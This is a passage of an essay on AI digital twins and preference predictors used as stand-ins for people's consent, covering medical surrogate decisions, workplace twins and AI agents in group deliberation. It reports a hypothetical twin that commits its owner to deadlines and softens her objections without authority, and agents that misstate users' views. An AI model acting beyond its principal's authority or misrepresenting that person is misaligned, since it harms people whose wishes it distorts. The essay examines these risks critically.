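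Stereotyping explains much of the rest. The gap between a full twin and one built only from demographic facts was smaller still, at 0.132. Someone whose opinions are unusual for her age, income and politics will therefore tend to get a twin with typical ones. The twins also showed representation bias, in that they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Interviews may reduce this bias a little, since in Park and colleagues' survey results they cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups from about 12 points to 8.

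The twins also had ideological biases. They were more likely than their originals to say that people can be trusted and that they would pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more comfortable with technology, accepting hiring by algorithm more easily and finding targeted advertising less intrusive. This is a problem for consent because many of the requests a digital twin might handle would come from technology companies asking to use the person's data, and a twin that objects less than the person does would say "yes" too often.

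Finally, the twins were too rational. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to give it whether or not the person knew it. Consent is supposed to be informed, but a twin's better-informed answer cannot safely be treated as the person's considered will. The extra knowledge comes with the general model's values, and we cannot tell which of the two changed the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that such a system may be more promising as a well-informed adviser than as a carbon copy.

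The twins were not consistently rational. Many people keep whatever option they start with. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, where a real effect should also have appeared. The most likely explanation is that the model was trained on text about the famous experiment.

### Would a better model help?

Peng and colleagues tried several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' data, and Centaur, a model trained to predict behaviour in psychology experiments. Ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off gave the highest correlation of any setup, 0.232.

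They also gave the same personal data to a conventional statistical program. Unlike the twins, it could learn from up to 650 other participants' answers to the question it had to predict. The correlation between its predictions and the real answers still stayed below 0.29. This seems to me the more worrying of the two results, because it suggests that much of the problem lies in the data. Psychologists spent decades designing those questionnaires, yet a person's answers to all of them don't predict very well how she will answer a new question.

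A fair objection to reading too much into this is that the twins were built only from questionnaires, and Park and colleagues had found that interviews work better. In a 2026 revision of their paper, they reran the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Peng and colleagues had complained that nobody outside the team could tell how much the interview overlapped with the test. Park and colleagues responded by screening 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for near-duplicates, and they flagged 27 survey questions and removed them for a separate check. They maintain that rich self-reports make simulations of specific people more accurate and reduce several of the distortions. But they concede that the simulations still behaved too rationally in the economic games, and they don't claim that simulated answers can replace human ones.

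The revision gives the 2024 result some support, but not independent support, because it uses the same participants and interviews, which the team keeps private for good reason. After designing the study and collecting the data, three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. The revision also shows how much it matters that participants were retested after only two weeks. On 108 of the 131 survey questions the team could compare, participants were more consistent over two weeks than other researchers had found people to be over the longer gaps in the survey's own panels. If a construct were built from an interview several years old, the person's answers would have changed more since then.

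The revision's most useful suggestion for a copy used as a witness is to add records of the person's behaviour to what they say about themselves. It cites work in which a model with a log of someone's everyday computer use predicted their later behaviour with calibrated confidence, meaning that when it put the chance at 70%, it was right about 70% of the time. A doctor or lawyer could use a witness like that because they would know when to ignore it.

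### The philosopher and his imitation

Another way to test a construct is to see whether it fools people who know the original. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) further trained GPT-3, an earlier language model, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions. Participants saw Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model and tried to pick out his.

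The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his real answer 51% of the time. Blind guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to reach 80%. A group of 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Another 98 ordinary participants, who had to distinguish the model's responses from a human philosopher's, scored close to chance. If the experts either recognised the real answer or guessed blindly among all five, they recognised it about 39% of the time (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51).

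That is an impressive imitation for a model of its day. It shows that the model could write things that people who knew Dennett's work well would accept as his, but not whether he agreed with them. Experts might accept an answer that got his position wrong if it sounded like him, and spot the machine's answer when it got his position right in flat prose. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own, so the machine's text fitted their idea of Dennett better than his own answer did. Friends and relatives could make the same mistake about a construct of Ann. Judge Lang in effect took this test when he felt that the Pelkey avatar was genuine, but he was the only participant and had no real answer to compare it with.

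Dennett was also an unusually easy subject. He had published for decades on the kind of thing the researchers asked him about, while few people have written even a page on the questions where their consent would matter. The model produced four answers to every question, which is harmless in a quiz. But if the question is whether to sell Ann's house, and the model answers "yes" three times and "no" once, somebody has to decide which answer to treat as Ann's. Turning off the model's randomness would produce a single answer but hide the disagreement.

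### Predicting a choice and making it

Suppose all of these problems are solved, and a construct has matched Ann on every question put to them both. Its next answer is an excellent forecast of hers. If Ann answers differently, the mistake is in the forecast. She may have learned something since the interview or simply feel differently today, and she doesn't have to give a reason.

Sometimes a person may not yet have a decision to forecast. Park and colleagues' participants changed their answers to almost one survey question in five after two weeks. Some had presumably changed their minds, and others had probably never had a settled view and made one up each time. When a person has no settled view, the construct can't be reporting a decision she has already made, because she would only reach one by being asked. The construct also had no money at stake when it predicted a participant's generosity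 in the dictator game, whereas she took home less if she gave money away.

Park and colleagues needed participants' consent before they could build any models, and they spent more than six months working with their university's ethics board on how to ask for it. They warned participants that the models might become more powerful and infer more about them than is now feasible, and they promised to honour requests to remove data for 25 years. If a participant asked to withdraw, her construct might still answer that she would be happy to stay. That might even be the best prediction available from what she told the interviewer in 2024, but the researchers would still have to delete both her interview and the construct.

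## The simulated patient: predicting a treatment choice

People can usually object when a construct gets their wishes wrong, but patients who have lost the capacity to make medical decisions can't. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped, leaving her with severe brain damage from lack of oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by artificial nutrition and hydration. She never wrote an advance directive, a document that sets out what treatment someone would want after losing capacity, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Earp and colleagues propose to help families like hers by building a model of the patient to predict what treatment the patient would want.

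### Choosing as she would have chosen

In many places S's family would have to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) points out that this rule combines a factual question about what she would have decided in these circumstances, had her capacity been intact, with the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer.

The moral claim rests on S's former autonomy, her past ability to run her life by her own values. Before her collapse, she could have refused a feeding tube for reasons her doctors thought foolish, and they would have had to accept her refusal. If her incapacity entitled other people to apply their own ideas of a life worth living, she would lose that protection when she could least defend herself. Her values also matter practically. When one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one, doctors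 often can't say which is best without knowing how the patient weighs the two.

Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out the usual order of standards for surrogate decisions. The patient's own instructions come first, whether she wrote them in a directive or gave them in a planning conversation. Without instructions, the surrogate works out her presumed preference from her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. Preference predictors belong to this second step. If nobody knows anything about her preferences, the surrogate does what would benefit her most.

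Even there, "what she would have chosen" is ambiguous. Some patients fear needles so much that they would refuse an intravenous drug they badly need, and a literal prediction for them would be "no". Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reject that answer. They want a predictor to identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which is close to her considered will. This is sensible, but it makes the predictor harder to test. Researchers can record what people say they would choose, but a predictor that rightly discounted the fear of needles would be marked wrong against that record.

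### How often surrogates guess right

Nobody can ask S for the right answer, so researchers study people who can still give one. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review that the three had published the year before. The review covered 16 studies in which researchers asked people what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios, then asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left you in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. After a few months, your doctor thinks you are unlikely to wake up. Would you want anyone to try to revive you if your heart stopped?

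Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 predictions, the surrogates correctly predicted the patient's treatment choice about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin who would have been appointed by law, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors did even worse.

Later work gives similar figures. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies with scenarios involving dementia or another loss of mental ability, and reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. It gives more reason to think that conversation helps, since in one study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were considerably more accurate. Perhaps conversation helps only when it covers specific treatments, such as ventilators, rather than vague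 wishes like "not wanting to be a burden."

Earp and colleagues wrote in 2024 that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance". That understates their accuracy if chance means a coin toss, which would be right half the time. But a coin toss is a poor comparison, because in many of these scenarios most people want the same thing, and someone who knew only what most people want could predict quite well.

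### From a rule for everybody to a model of one patient

Shalowitz and colleagues tried this. Surveys had shown that most Americans consider being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate at least as bad as death, and that many would want life-saving treatment if it offered even a 1% chance of a state they found acceptable. The researchers turned these findings into a rule that predicts "treat" when the patient has at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and "don't treat" otherwise. They applied it to the scenarios from the earlier studies that it could handle. The rule matched the patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates did so in 78.4%.

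Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Families only tied with the rule, even though it uses no information about the patient apart from the prognosis. Their knowledge may still be useful, because the rule is wrong about every patient who disagrees with the majority. Relatives may be right about some of those patients but make enough mistakes about other patients to cancel out the advantage.

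In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into a formal proposal for a Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, researchers would first survey many people about their circumstances, their attitudes and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then estimate how characteristics such as age, religion and education correlate with those wishes. When S arrived in hospital, someone would enter her characteristics and diagnosis, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want tube feeding. Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use this estimate. It could be one of the things doctors and relatives discuss, a weak default that applied unless the surrogate objected, or a strong default that applied unless there was compelling evidence that it went against the patient's values.

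Many people seem to favour using patient preference predictors. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, report a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% of whom would want one used if a car accident left them incapacitated. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour.

Philosophers were more critical. They argued that respecting a patient's autonomy means deciding on grounds she would recognise as her own, and that a prediction from her demographic profile doesn't do this even when it is correct. If 80% of women like S would refuse tube feeding, that is a fact about other women. S might have reached the same view by thinking about her grandmother's last years, but she wouldn't have reached it because of her age and education.

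Earp and colleagues responded with the personalised predictor, or P4. They describe it as a "digital psychological twin", and in the terms used here it is a construct. To build one for S, someone would collect her emails, blog posts, social media activity and records of her earlier treatment decisions. They would also include her answers to any questions about hypothetical treatments, and her results from any games designed to show how she traded one value against another. After her collapse, relatives could add what they knew about her. The builders would then train a general language model further on this material, repeating the medically relevant parts more often to give them more influence. A doctor would describe S's condition to the model and ask what she would want. Earp and colleagues also hope to predict how strongly she would hold that preference and how far she would want her family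 involved.

In the example, the population model predicts that most women like S would refuse the feeding, while her P4 gives a high probability that she herself would want it. If both worked as designed, the P4 would be much better evidence of what S would want.

A P4 could also give reasons. In the 2026 paper's example, a P4 reports that on 6 June 1990 a patient called John emailed Jack, whose father couldn't communicate after a stroke, to say that he would never want to be kept alive like that. John's family could weigh the email against everything else they knew about him, but they would have to find it first, because a language model can make up an email.

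### The Swiss prototype

Earp and colleagues had not yet finished or formally tested a P4 when they published that paper in April 2026. The nearest thing to one came from two of its critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox. In 2024 they had objected that such a model could not understand the reasoning behind a patient's preferences and might default to the most common view in its training data. In 2025 they and their colleagues published *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* in the journal NEJM AI.

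The researchers used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland who had taken part in a long-running European survey of health and ageing. They built three models to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. The first used only demographic facts, the second used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third added richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. The best model had an average accuracy of 70.6%. All three models predicted the participants' answers more accurately than the participants' own partners did, and the best was at least as accurate as surrogates in most earlier studies.

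Whether 70.6% is a good result depends on how many participants wanted CPR, since a program that always answered "yes" would be right about everyone who did. The hosts of the podcast Code & Cure say that a fair number of partners answered "I don't know". If the researchers counted those answers as errors, the models gained an advantage over partners by always guessing. At a bedside, a partner who admits to not knowing is more useful than one who guesses, because the doctors then know to look elsewhere.

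Some of the answers the models had to predict may have been based on a mistake about CPR. Three members of the team had earlier worked on a national survey of older adults in Switzerland, reported in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023). It found that people who overestimated how many patients survive CPR were more likely to want it. The link may run either way, since people who want to be revived may prefer to believe that CPR works. But if some participants wanted CPR because they overestimated their chances, a model scores best by predicting the choices they based on that mistake. Its prediction could be accurate and still differ from what those people would want if a doctor told them the real figures.

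The prototype is also far from a digital twin of S, since it answers only one yes-or-no question, about an emergency most people have at least seen on television. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) describes the field as a race toward increasingly complex models, driven by the assumption that more data and better methods will bring the models closer to what patients want. Peng and colleagues' twins are a reason to doubt that assumption, because 500 personal answers hardly improved them.

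### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that better engineering would not fix the P4. If the patient's digital records contain evidence of what she would want, the family can read it themselves. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from its general training, so it still judges the patient by other people, the practice it was designed to replace.

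Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. In one version of the case, Alice had told a close friend in a message a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 trained on her messages correctly predicts that she wouldn't want life support, but her family would have learned more from reading the message itself, including that it was recent and came from a long, serious conversation.

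In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, and the P4 reports that she wants to stay on life support. Her family can't tell from the output that nothing she wrote supports it. If the model imitates her style, the problem is worse, because they will then recognise her voice in a sentence that isn't based on her views.

In the version that Marchegiani thinks most realistic, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people was a sin, and she often wrote in support of this. She had recently told a friend that she was losing her faith and rethinking the matter, but she kept telling her family the old view because she feared their judgement. A model trained on this evidence will tend to reproduce whatever she wrote most often. Giving more weight to private messages wouldn't help, since she wrote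 privately to both her family and her friend.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would use vector search, which turns each passage of text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software would convert the doctor's question in the same way and look for the passages closest to it. It would then show Alice's own words, with the date, the context and a link to the original, sorted into passages that favour treatment and passages that oppose it. The family and doctors would decide what the passages mean. This would keep the interpretive distance that the Arizona judges thought the Pelkey video had erased.

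The retriever does intrude more on privacy. A P4 might hint at an affair, whereas the retriever could show the messages themselves to the patient's husband. Marchegiani acknowledges this and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could check the results first. The retriever also does some interpretation. Marchegiani's sample output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as evidence against life support, and a line about the importance of her faith, from an email to a colleague, as evidence for it. Neither is about life support. Many organ donors would want doctors to do everything possible first, so the software makes a small prediction when it counts the registration as evidence against life support.

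### What Earp and colleagues could reply

The 2026 defence of the P4 appeared a month before Marchegiani's paper, so it doesn't respond to her, but it provides material for a reply. The best reply is that her two cases leave out a third, in which the records contain many clues to the patient's wishes but no statement of them. Suppose a man never wrote about ventilators, but over twenty years he turned down offers of help, moved out of his daughter's house when she started cooking for him, and gave up sailing once he needed someone else to handle the boat. His brother would reasonably suspect that he wouldn't want to live on a machine.

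Suppose five such facts are each 1.5 times as likely to be true of a man who would refuse the ventilator as of one who would accept it. If the facts are independent and the odds of refusal start even, the five together raise those odds to about 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵), a probability of 88%. A search for his views on ventilators might well return none of these facts.

The calculation makes the model look better than it is, because it treats five signs of the same stubbornness as independent. The 1.5 also comes from how other people behave, so Marchegiani could object that the prediction still rests on population statistics. But the brother's inference does too, because he learned from other men what it usually means when a man refuses help. If that disqualifies the model, it also disqualifies most of what surrogates do when they lack an explicit statement. Earp and colleagues complain, with some justice,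 that critics hold the P4 to a standard no human surrogate meets.

Their other replies are more practical. They point out that some patients have no surrogate, and for them even a mediocre prediction may be the only personal information available. They say that a model's tendency to fall back on its general training is a technical fault that its builders can reduce. They also expect that accuracy near Park and colleagues' 85% would be much better than most surrogates' accuracy. But the raw figure behind that 85% is 69%, which is about what surrogates already achieve, though on different questions.

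Marchegiani's complaint about lost dates and contexts applies mainly to models trained on the records. A system could instead retrieve passages from the records, put them in the prompt and make a prediction that cites them. Alice's family would get both her messages and a prediction based on them, which they could ignore. The two proposals would then differ mostly in whether anyone should see the prediction.

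Much of the dispute is therefore empirical. Researchers could recruit people who can still answer for themselves, delete everything about illness and death from their records, and train a model on the rest. If it predicts their treatment choices no better than a model given only demographic facts, Marchegiani is right that a P4 without direct evidence is unhelpful. Researchers could also give one group of relatives the retrieved passages and another group the model's prediction, and see which group guesses the patients' choices better. Neither experiment would show whether a correct prediction based on other people's behaviour respects the patient, because both measure only accuracy.

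### Why nobody can mark the answer

These experiments would use healthy volunteers. A prediction about S herself is much harder to check, because she can't answer now and may have left no record of what she thought. If her doctors stop the feeding, she will die, and nobody will ever be able to ask her. Earp and colleagues accept that every method has this problem, including asking her mother.

Healthy people's answers are an imperfect substitute. Someone filling in a questionnaire may give the answer that sounds brave or considerate. People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable but roughly 30% changed unpredictably. If that figure applied to a single yes-or-no question, a model that reproduced last year's answers perfectly would match only 70% of this year's. Surrogates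 and the Swiss prototype are already right about that often, so some of their errors may be unavoidable.

When an incapacitated patient recovers, his view of the treatment he received doesn't prove whether his P4 predicted his choice correctly. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish between what a person would have chosen and what he later endorses. Suppose a P4 predicts that a man would refuse a ventilator, but he is put on one, wakes after three weeks and says he is grateful. He may have opposed ventilators until then, in which case the prediction was correct and the experience changed him. If it changed him enough, it may even be doubtful whether he can speak for the man who went into hospital.

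A treatment can change a patient's later opinion of it, for better or worse. Wilkinson and colleagues call a preference self-reinforcing when people come to favour whichever option they got. A patient who adapts to life after losing a leg may be glad of the amputation, though he would have been equally glad to have kept the leg and taken the risk. Preferences can also be self-negating. When both options are bad, a patient may regret whichever one he received, and his regret would seem to refute any prediction of his choice.

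The evidence is also one-sided, because only survivors can give it. Imagine that a P4 handles 200 patients. It predicts that 100 would want treatment, and doctors treat them. Sixty recover, and 54 of those say they are glad, which looks like a success rate of 90%. It predicts that the other 100 would refuse, and they die untreated. If 30 of them would have wanted treatment, none can report the error. Asking recovered patients can therefore reveal some wrong predictions of "yes", but it can't reveal a wrong "no" when the patient has died.

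Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a real case with the same structure. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure, refused a transplant when she was 12. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad. If she had died at 13, nobody could have found out whether she would have stood by her refusal. Her being glad at 18 also doesn't show that her doctors should have overruled her at 12, since being free to refuse may have allowed her to reconsider.

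Researchers can only compare methods. Earp and colleagues suggest following people who are close to losing capacity, predicting their wishes from older records, and comparing the predictions with what they say shortly before they lose capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This could show that one predictor is more accurate than another or than the family, but not that its prediction for S is right.

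### Margo before and after

Unlike many people with dementia, S has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones. The best-known discussion of this conflict concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She enjoyed a mystery novel she could not follow, liked peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and painted much the same picture day after day. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

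In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had Alzheimer's. He concluded that if she now got pneumonia that antibiotics would cure, respecting her autonomy would mean withholding them.

He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes her life as a whole go well. Margo still has experiences, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. The woman who signed the document could, and she thought that ending her life in dementia would spoil it. On his account, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character, including by deciding in advance how the last part should go. Margo's present contentment doesn't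 cancel that decision, because she is no longer able to reconsider it.

Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that Dworkin had overestimated both advance directives and the people who sign them. Many people take life as it comes and have no plan for its overall shape. Those who do write directives may know little about dementia and picture only misery. A competent patient who learns that an illness is more bearable than she feared can revoke her instructions, but Margo can't. Dresser also questioned whether someone whose memories and character have changed so much is still the same person in the sense needed for her earlier directive to bind her. She would have doctors base their decision on the patient as she is now, who is happy and would benefit from antibiotics.

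Dworkin is right that a later wish doesn't automatically override an earlier one. If a delirious patient begs for a treatment she has always refused on religious grounds, her doctors have good reason to respect the refusal, because she will be appalled by the treatment when she recovers. But Margo won't return to her old values, so she won't later feel betrayed if she gets the antibiotics. That makes it hard to accept letting a cheerful woman die to protect the shape of a life she no longer has any idea of. English law leaves room for such doubts. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance refusal loses its force if the person has acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it.

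In a variant of the case, Margo never signed a directive, but a P4 trained on her old letters gives a 90% chance that she would have refused antibiotics in this condition. Dworkin's argument from autonomy depended on a decision she had made, and here she made none. He could still say that the prediction is evidence about her critical interests, but that is a much weaker reason to let her die, and Dresser's objections apply to it more strongly than to the directive. Whatever one thinks of the directive, a prediction shouldn't outweigh a patient's evident wish to go on living.

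The builders of a P4 could easily decide this question without noticing, because choosing the last date of the training data looks like a technical matter. In a case like Margo's, that date largely determines whose wishes the model predicts. If they train it only on what Margo wrote before her diagnosis, it will predict the earlier woman's wishes. Adding the nurses' notes from last month would bring in the later woman's. Earp and colleagues want to know what patients valued when they were last autonomous, but they also say that doctors should ask about the patient's current attitudes, which may deserve weight in their own right.

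### A prediction and a signature

A prediction of what S would choose is not her consent, however accurate it is. Funer and Hempeler support this by citing the bioethicists Buchanan and Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Signing one does something, as making a promise does. The Mental Capacity Act treats a valid and applicable advance refusal as though the patient had made it, with capacity, at the time the question arises, but it doesn't treat a forecast of what she might have refused that way.

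The bioethicist Marco Annoni goes further and argues that even a preference found in a patient's own messages lacks this authority unless she expressed it in an act of self-determination. Marchegiani replies that some private exchanges qualify, such as a long conversation with a friend in which the patient decides to donate her organs. Annoni seems right about most of what people write. Someone who writes "I'd rather die than end up like that" is often just commenting on another person's condition. But the remark is still evidence, and a surrogate should not ignore it.

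A surrogate can also use a model's prediction as evidence, and how much weight it deserves depends on how reliable the surrogate and the model are. Suppose a patient's sister is right 68% of the time and a model is right 70.6% of the time. Assume also that their errors are independent, that each is equally reliable about "yes" and "no", and that the two answers were equally likely at the start. If the sister and the model agree, the chance that they are right is about 84%. If they disagree, the model has a 53% chance of being right. In practice, both will tend to be wrong about the same unusual patients, so the chance that they are right when they agree is lower than 84%.

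These figures support using a prediction as something to discuss, and perhaps as a weak default for a patient with no family. They count against a strong default, under which a three-point difference in accuracy would be enough for a program's prediction to override the judgment of a sister who has to live with the result. A surrogate also needs to know what the prediction is based on. If it comes from Alice's message to her friend, the family should read the message. A prediction based on the habits of people her age should be presented with the population statistics, not in her voice.

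Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 might fill in a draft advance directive while the patient still has capacity, so that she could correct and approve it. If the model had written "I would not want artificial feeding if I were permanently unconscious" a year before S collapsed, and she had read it, thought it over and signed it, the decision would have been hers, even though a program wrote the sentence. Her doctors, however, could not tell from the signed directive whether she had read it.

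## The digital twin that agrees on its owner's behalf

Maya, the imaginary designer whose digital twin drafts her emails, is alive, competent and usually a few desks away, so a colleague who doubts something the twin has said for her can ask her. In her case, the twin's authority matters more than its accuracy. If Maya has told it never to accept work for her, it has no authority to accept an offer, even one she would gladly have accepted herself.

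### Maya's twin at work

Bonagiri and colleagues imagine that Maya buys a product that builds her digital twin from her emails, documents, calendar, meeting transcripts, samples of her voice and writing, and decisions on earlier projects. At first the twin drafts replies and summarises meetings. Then it resolves scheduling conflicts and comments on designs, and eventually it attends low-priority meetings in her place. Clients like the fast answers, and managers like how responsive she has become. Her colleagues start treating the twin's word as hers on routine matters, although nobody ever decides that it should count as hers.

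Meanwhile, the twin has committed her to deadlines she would have questioned and softened objections she would have put bluntly. It was trained on office emails, many of which she wrote in a hurry to people senior to her, so it may wrongly treat politeness as agreement. Rewriting her messages in that tone can reinforce the errors, because colleagues come to expect it and the rewritten messages become training data for the next version.

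Bonagiri and colleagues describe four gaps that arise when a twin acts for someone. People who get a message may not know whether Maya wrote it, the twin wrote it, or she approved the twin's draft. The twin can stay within a broad permission and still do something she would have refused in a particular case. Others may mistake the twin's tone and judgment for hers. If something goes wrong, Maya, her employer and the vendor can each blame the others.

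The main proposed safeguard splits consent into layers. Maya would give separate permission for collecting her data, modelling how she thinks, running simulations, acting on the results, speaking for her, sharing the model and reusing it. She might let the twin draft messages but not send them, or attend meetings but not agree to deadlines. Labels would show who produced each message, and logs would record the permissions and model version behind it. High-stakes actions would need her confirmation. She could also pause the twin, retire it, or dispute its actions without having to prove a technical fault.

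Confirmation is the strongest of these protections, because Maya makes the decision herself. It also uses up the time the twin was supposed to save. If she gets sixty approval requests a day, she will probably start approving them unread, and a client will then learn very little from her "yes" about what she wants.

### Diego's twin predicts him

Diego's therapist asks the twin whether a blunt message about avoidance would motivate him or shame him, and then decides what to do. The twin never writes to anyone or makes commitments in Diego's name, so it doesn't need his authority to make them, and rules about what software agents may do in the outside world would mostly not apply to it.

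The model can still harm Diego. If it predicts that he will drop out of therapy, his therapist may become guarded, which may lead him to trust her less and drop out. If he objects to something, she may treat the objection as a symptom that the model predicted. He may also have agreed to let the clinic use his records without realising that it would simulate him, which Bonagiri and colleagues regard as a separate thing to consent to.

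In England, another person cannot approve treatment for Diego while he has capacity. A lasting power of attorney for health and welfare takes effect only when the patient lacks capacity or the attorney reasonably believes he does. Until then, the doctors have to ask Diego rather than let the twin approve treatments, even though it already predicts what he would accept.

### Habermolt: deliberating for absent people

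AI agents already take part in discussions for absent people on a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). Each agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of their views. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges that memory sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, then picks a winner.

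Users can edit almost everything, including their agent's memory, opinions and rankings, and any statement it proposed. The site recalculates the winner after an edit. Once a week, it emails each user about the recent action by their agent that another language model picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

When Low and colleagues wrote, the site had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, on a scale where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who sit through one may differ from those who don't, so the comparison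 is suggestive at best. But it fits Peng and colleagues' finding that a general model's default patterns remain noticeable when it is given only a little personal information.

The group statements did better. In a test on ten discussions, two language models compared the site's winning statement with one that a model had written in one step, and judged which better represented each agent. One judge chose the site's statement 62% of the time, and the other 93%. But both relied on the agents' stored profiles and opinions, so a statement that repeated an agent's misunderstanding of its user would have scored well.

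The most important result for consent is that only eight of the 91 users whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. The silence of the other 83 doesn't establish approval, since many of them may never have looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12% of users whose agents misrepresent them make a revision, and that 5% of the rest do so because they have changed their minds. Silence then has a Bayes factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.08, in favour of the agent being right, which is almost no evidence.

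Correcting the memory also changes only what the agent writes afterward. A user whose agent has misstated her view in forty discussions has to find and correct each misstatement herself. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next runs. This is a sensible default for a voting system, but until then the user's ballot includes a preference that neither she nor her agent has formed.

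### The same result as if she had been there

Low and colleagues build on a definition from Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. On this definition, a program represents you in a group decision if the group ends up with an equivalent result, on average, to the one it would have reached with you taking part. More exactly, the program's shortfall is

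the largest difference between (the expected value of the result with you) and (the expected value of the result with the program)

across all the decision procedures, and all the ways of valuing results, that are under consideration.

Jarrett and colleagues did not simply test whether the program talks like you. They considered that test too strict, because a stand-in can word your objection differently without changing what the group decides. They also considered it too lenient, because small errors in single replies can build up over several rounds of discussion.

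The researchers tested the idea on data from 2,290 participants in Britain, who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, everyone criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in people's place, and tested them on people and questions that had not been in the training data. Participants' agreement with the final statement, as predicted by a model, hardly fell when the trained models wrote the criticisms. The researchers acknowledge that endorsement by the people themselves would be a firmer basis.

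One of their results shows a weakness in judging representation by outcomes. When they replaced just one person in a group, the final statement changed by about the same amount whether the stand-in was good or bad, probably because the mediator ignores criticisms that few others share. A stand-in can easily match your effect on a decision if that effect was small. If a motion passes by 900 votes to 100, a proxy who votes against your wishes doesn't change the result.

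The definition accounts for this because it uses the largest difference across many procedures. If one of them gave you a veto, it would expose a proxy who got your view wrong. But suppose a stranger steals your ballot and fills it in exactly as you would have, in every election and under every voting rule. He would pass the test despite having committed fraud. Conversely, if Maya sends a colleague to a meeting with full authority and he argues her case badly, the result may differ greatly from what she would have achieved, but he still had the right to speak for her. Matching outcomes is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for authorisation. Jarrett and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They built their stand-ins for simulation and warn against using them as substitutes for human accountability.

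### Where authority comes from

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the judge-made law on acting for others. It calls the person being represented the "principal" and the person acting for her the "agent".

An agent has *actual authority* to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, given what she has told or shown him. He has *apparent authority* when something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that he is authorised. The agent can't create it merely by claiming it. If he acts without either, the principal can still *ratify* the deal by approving it afterwards, provided she knows the important facts and accepts the whole deal.

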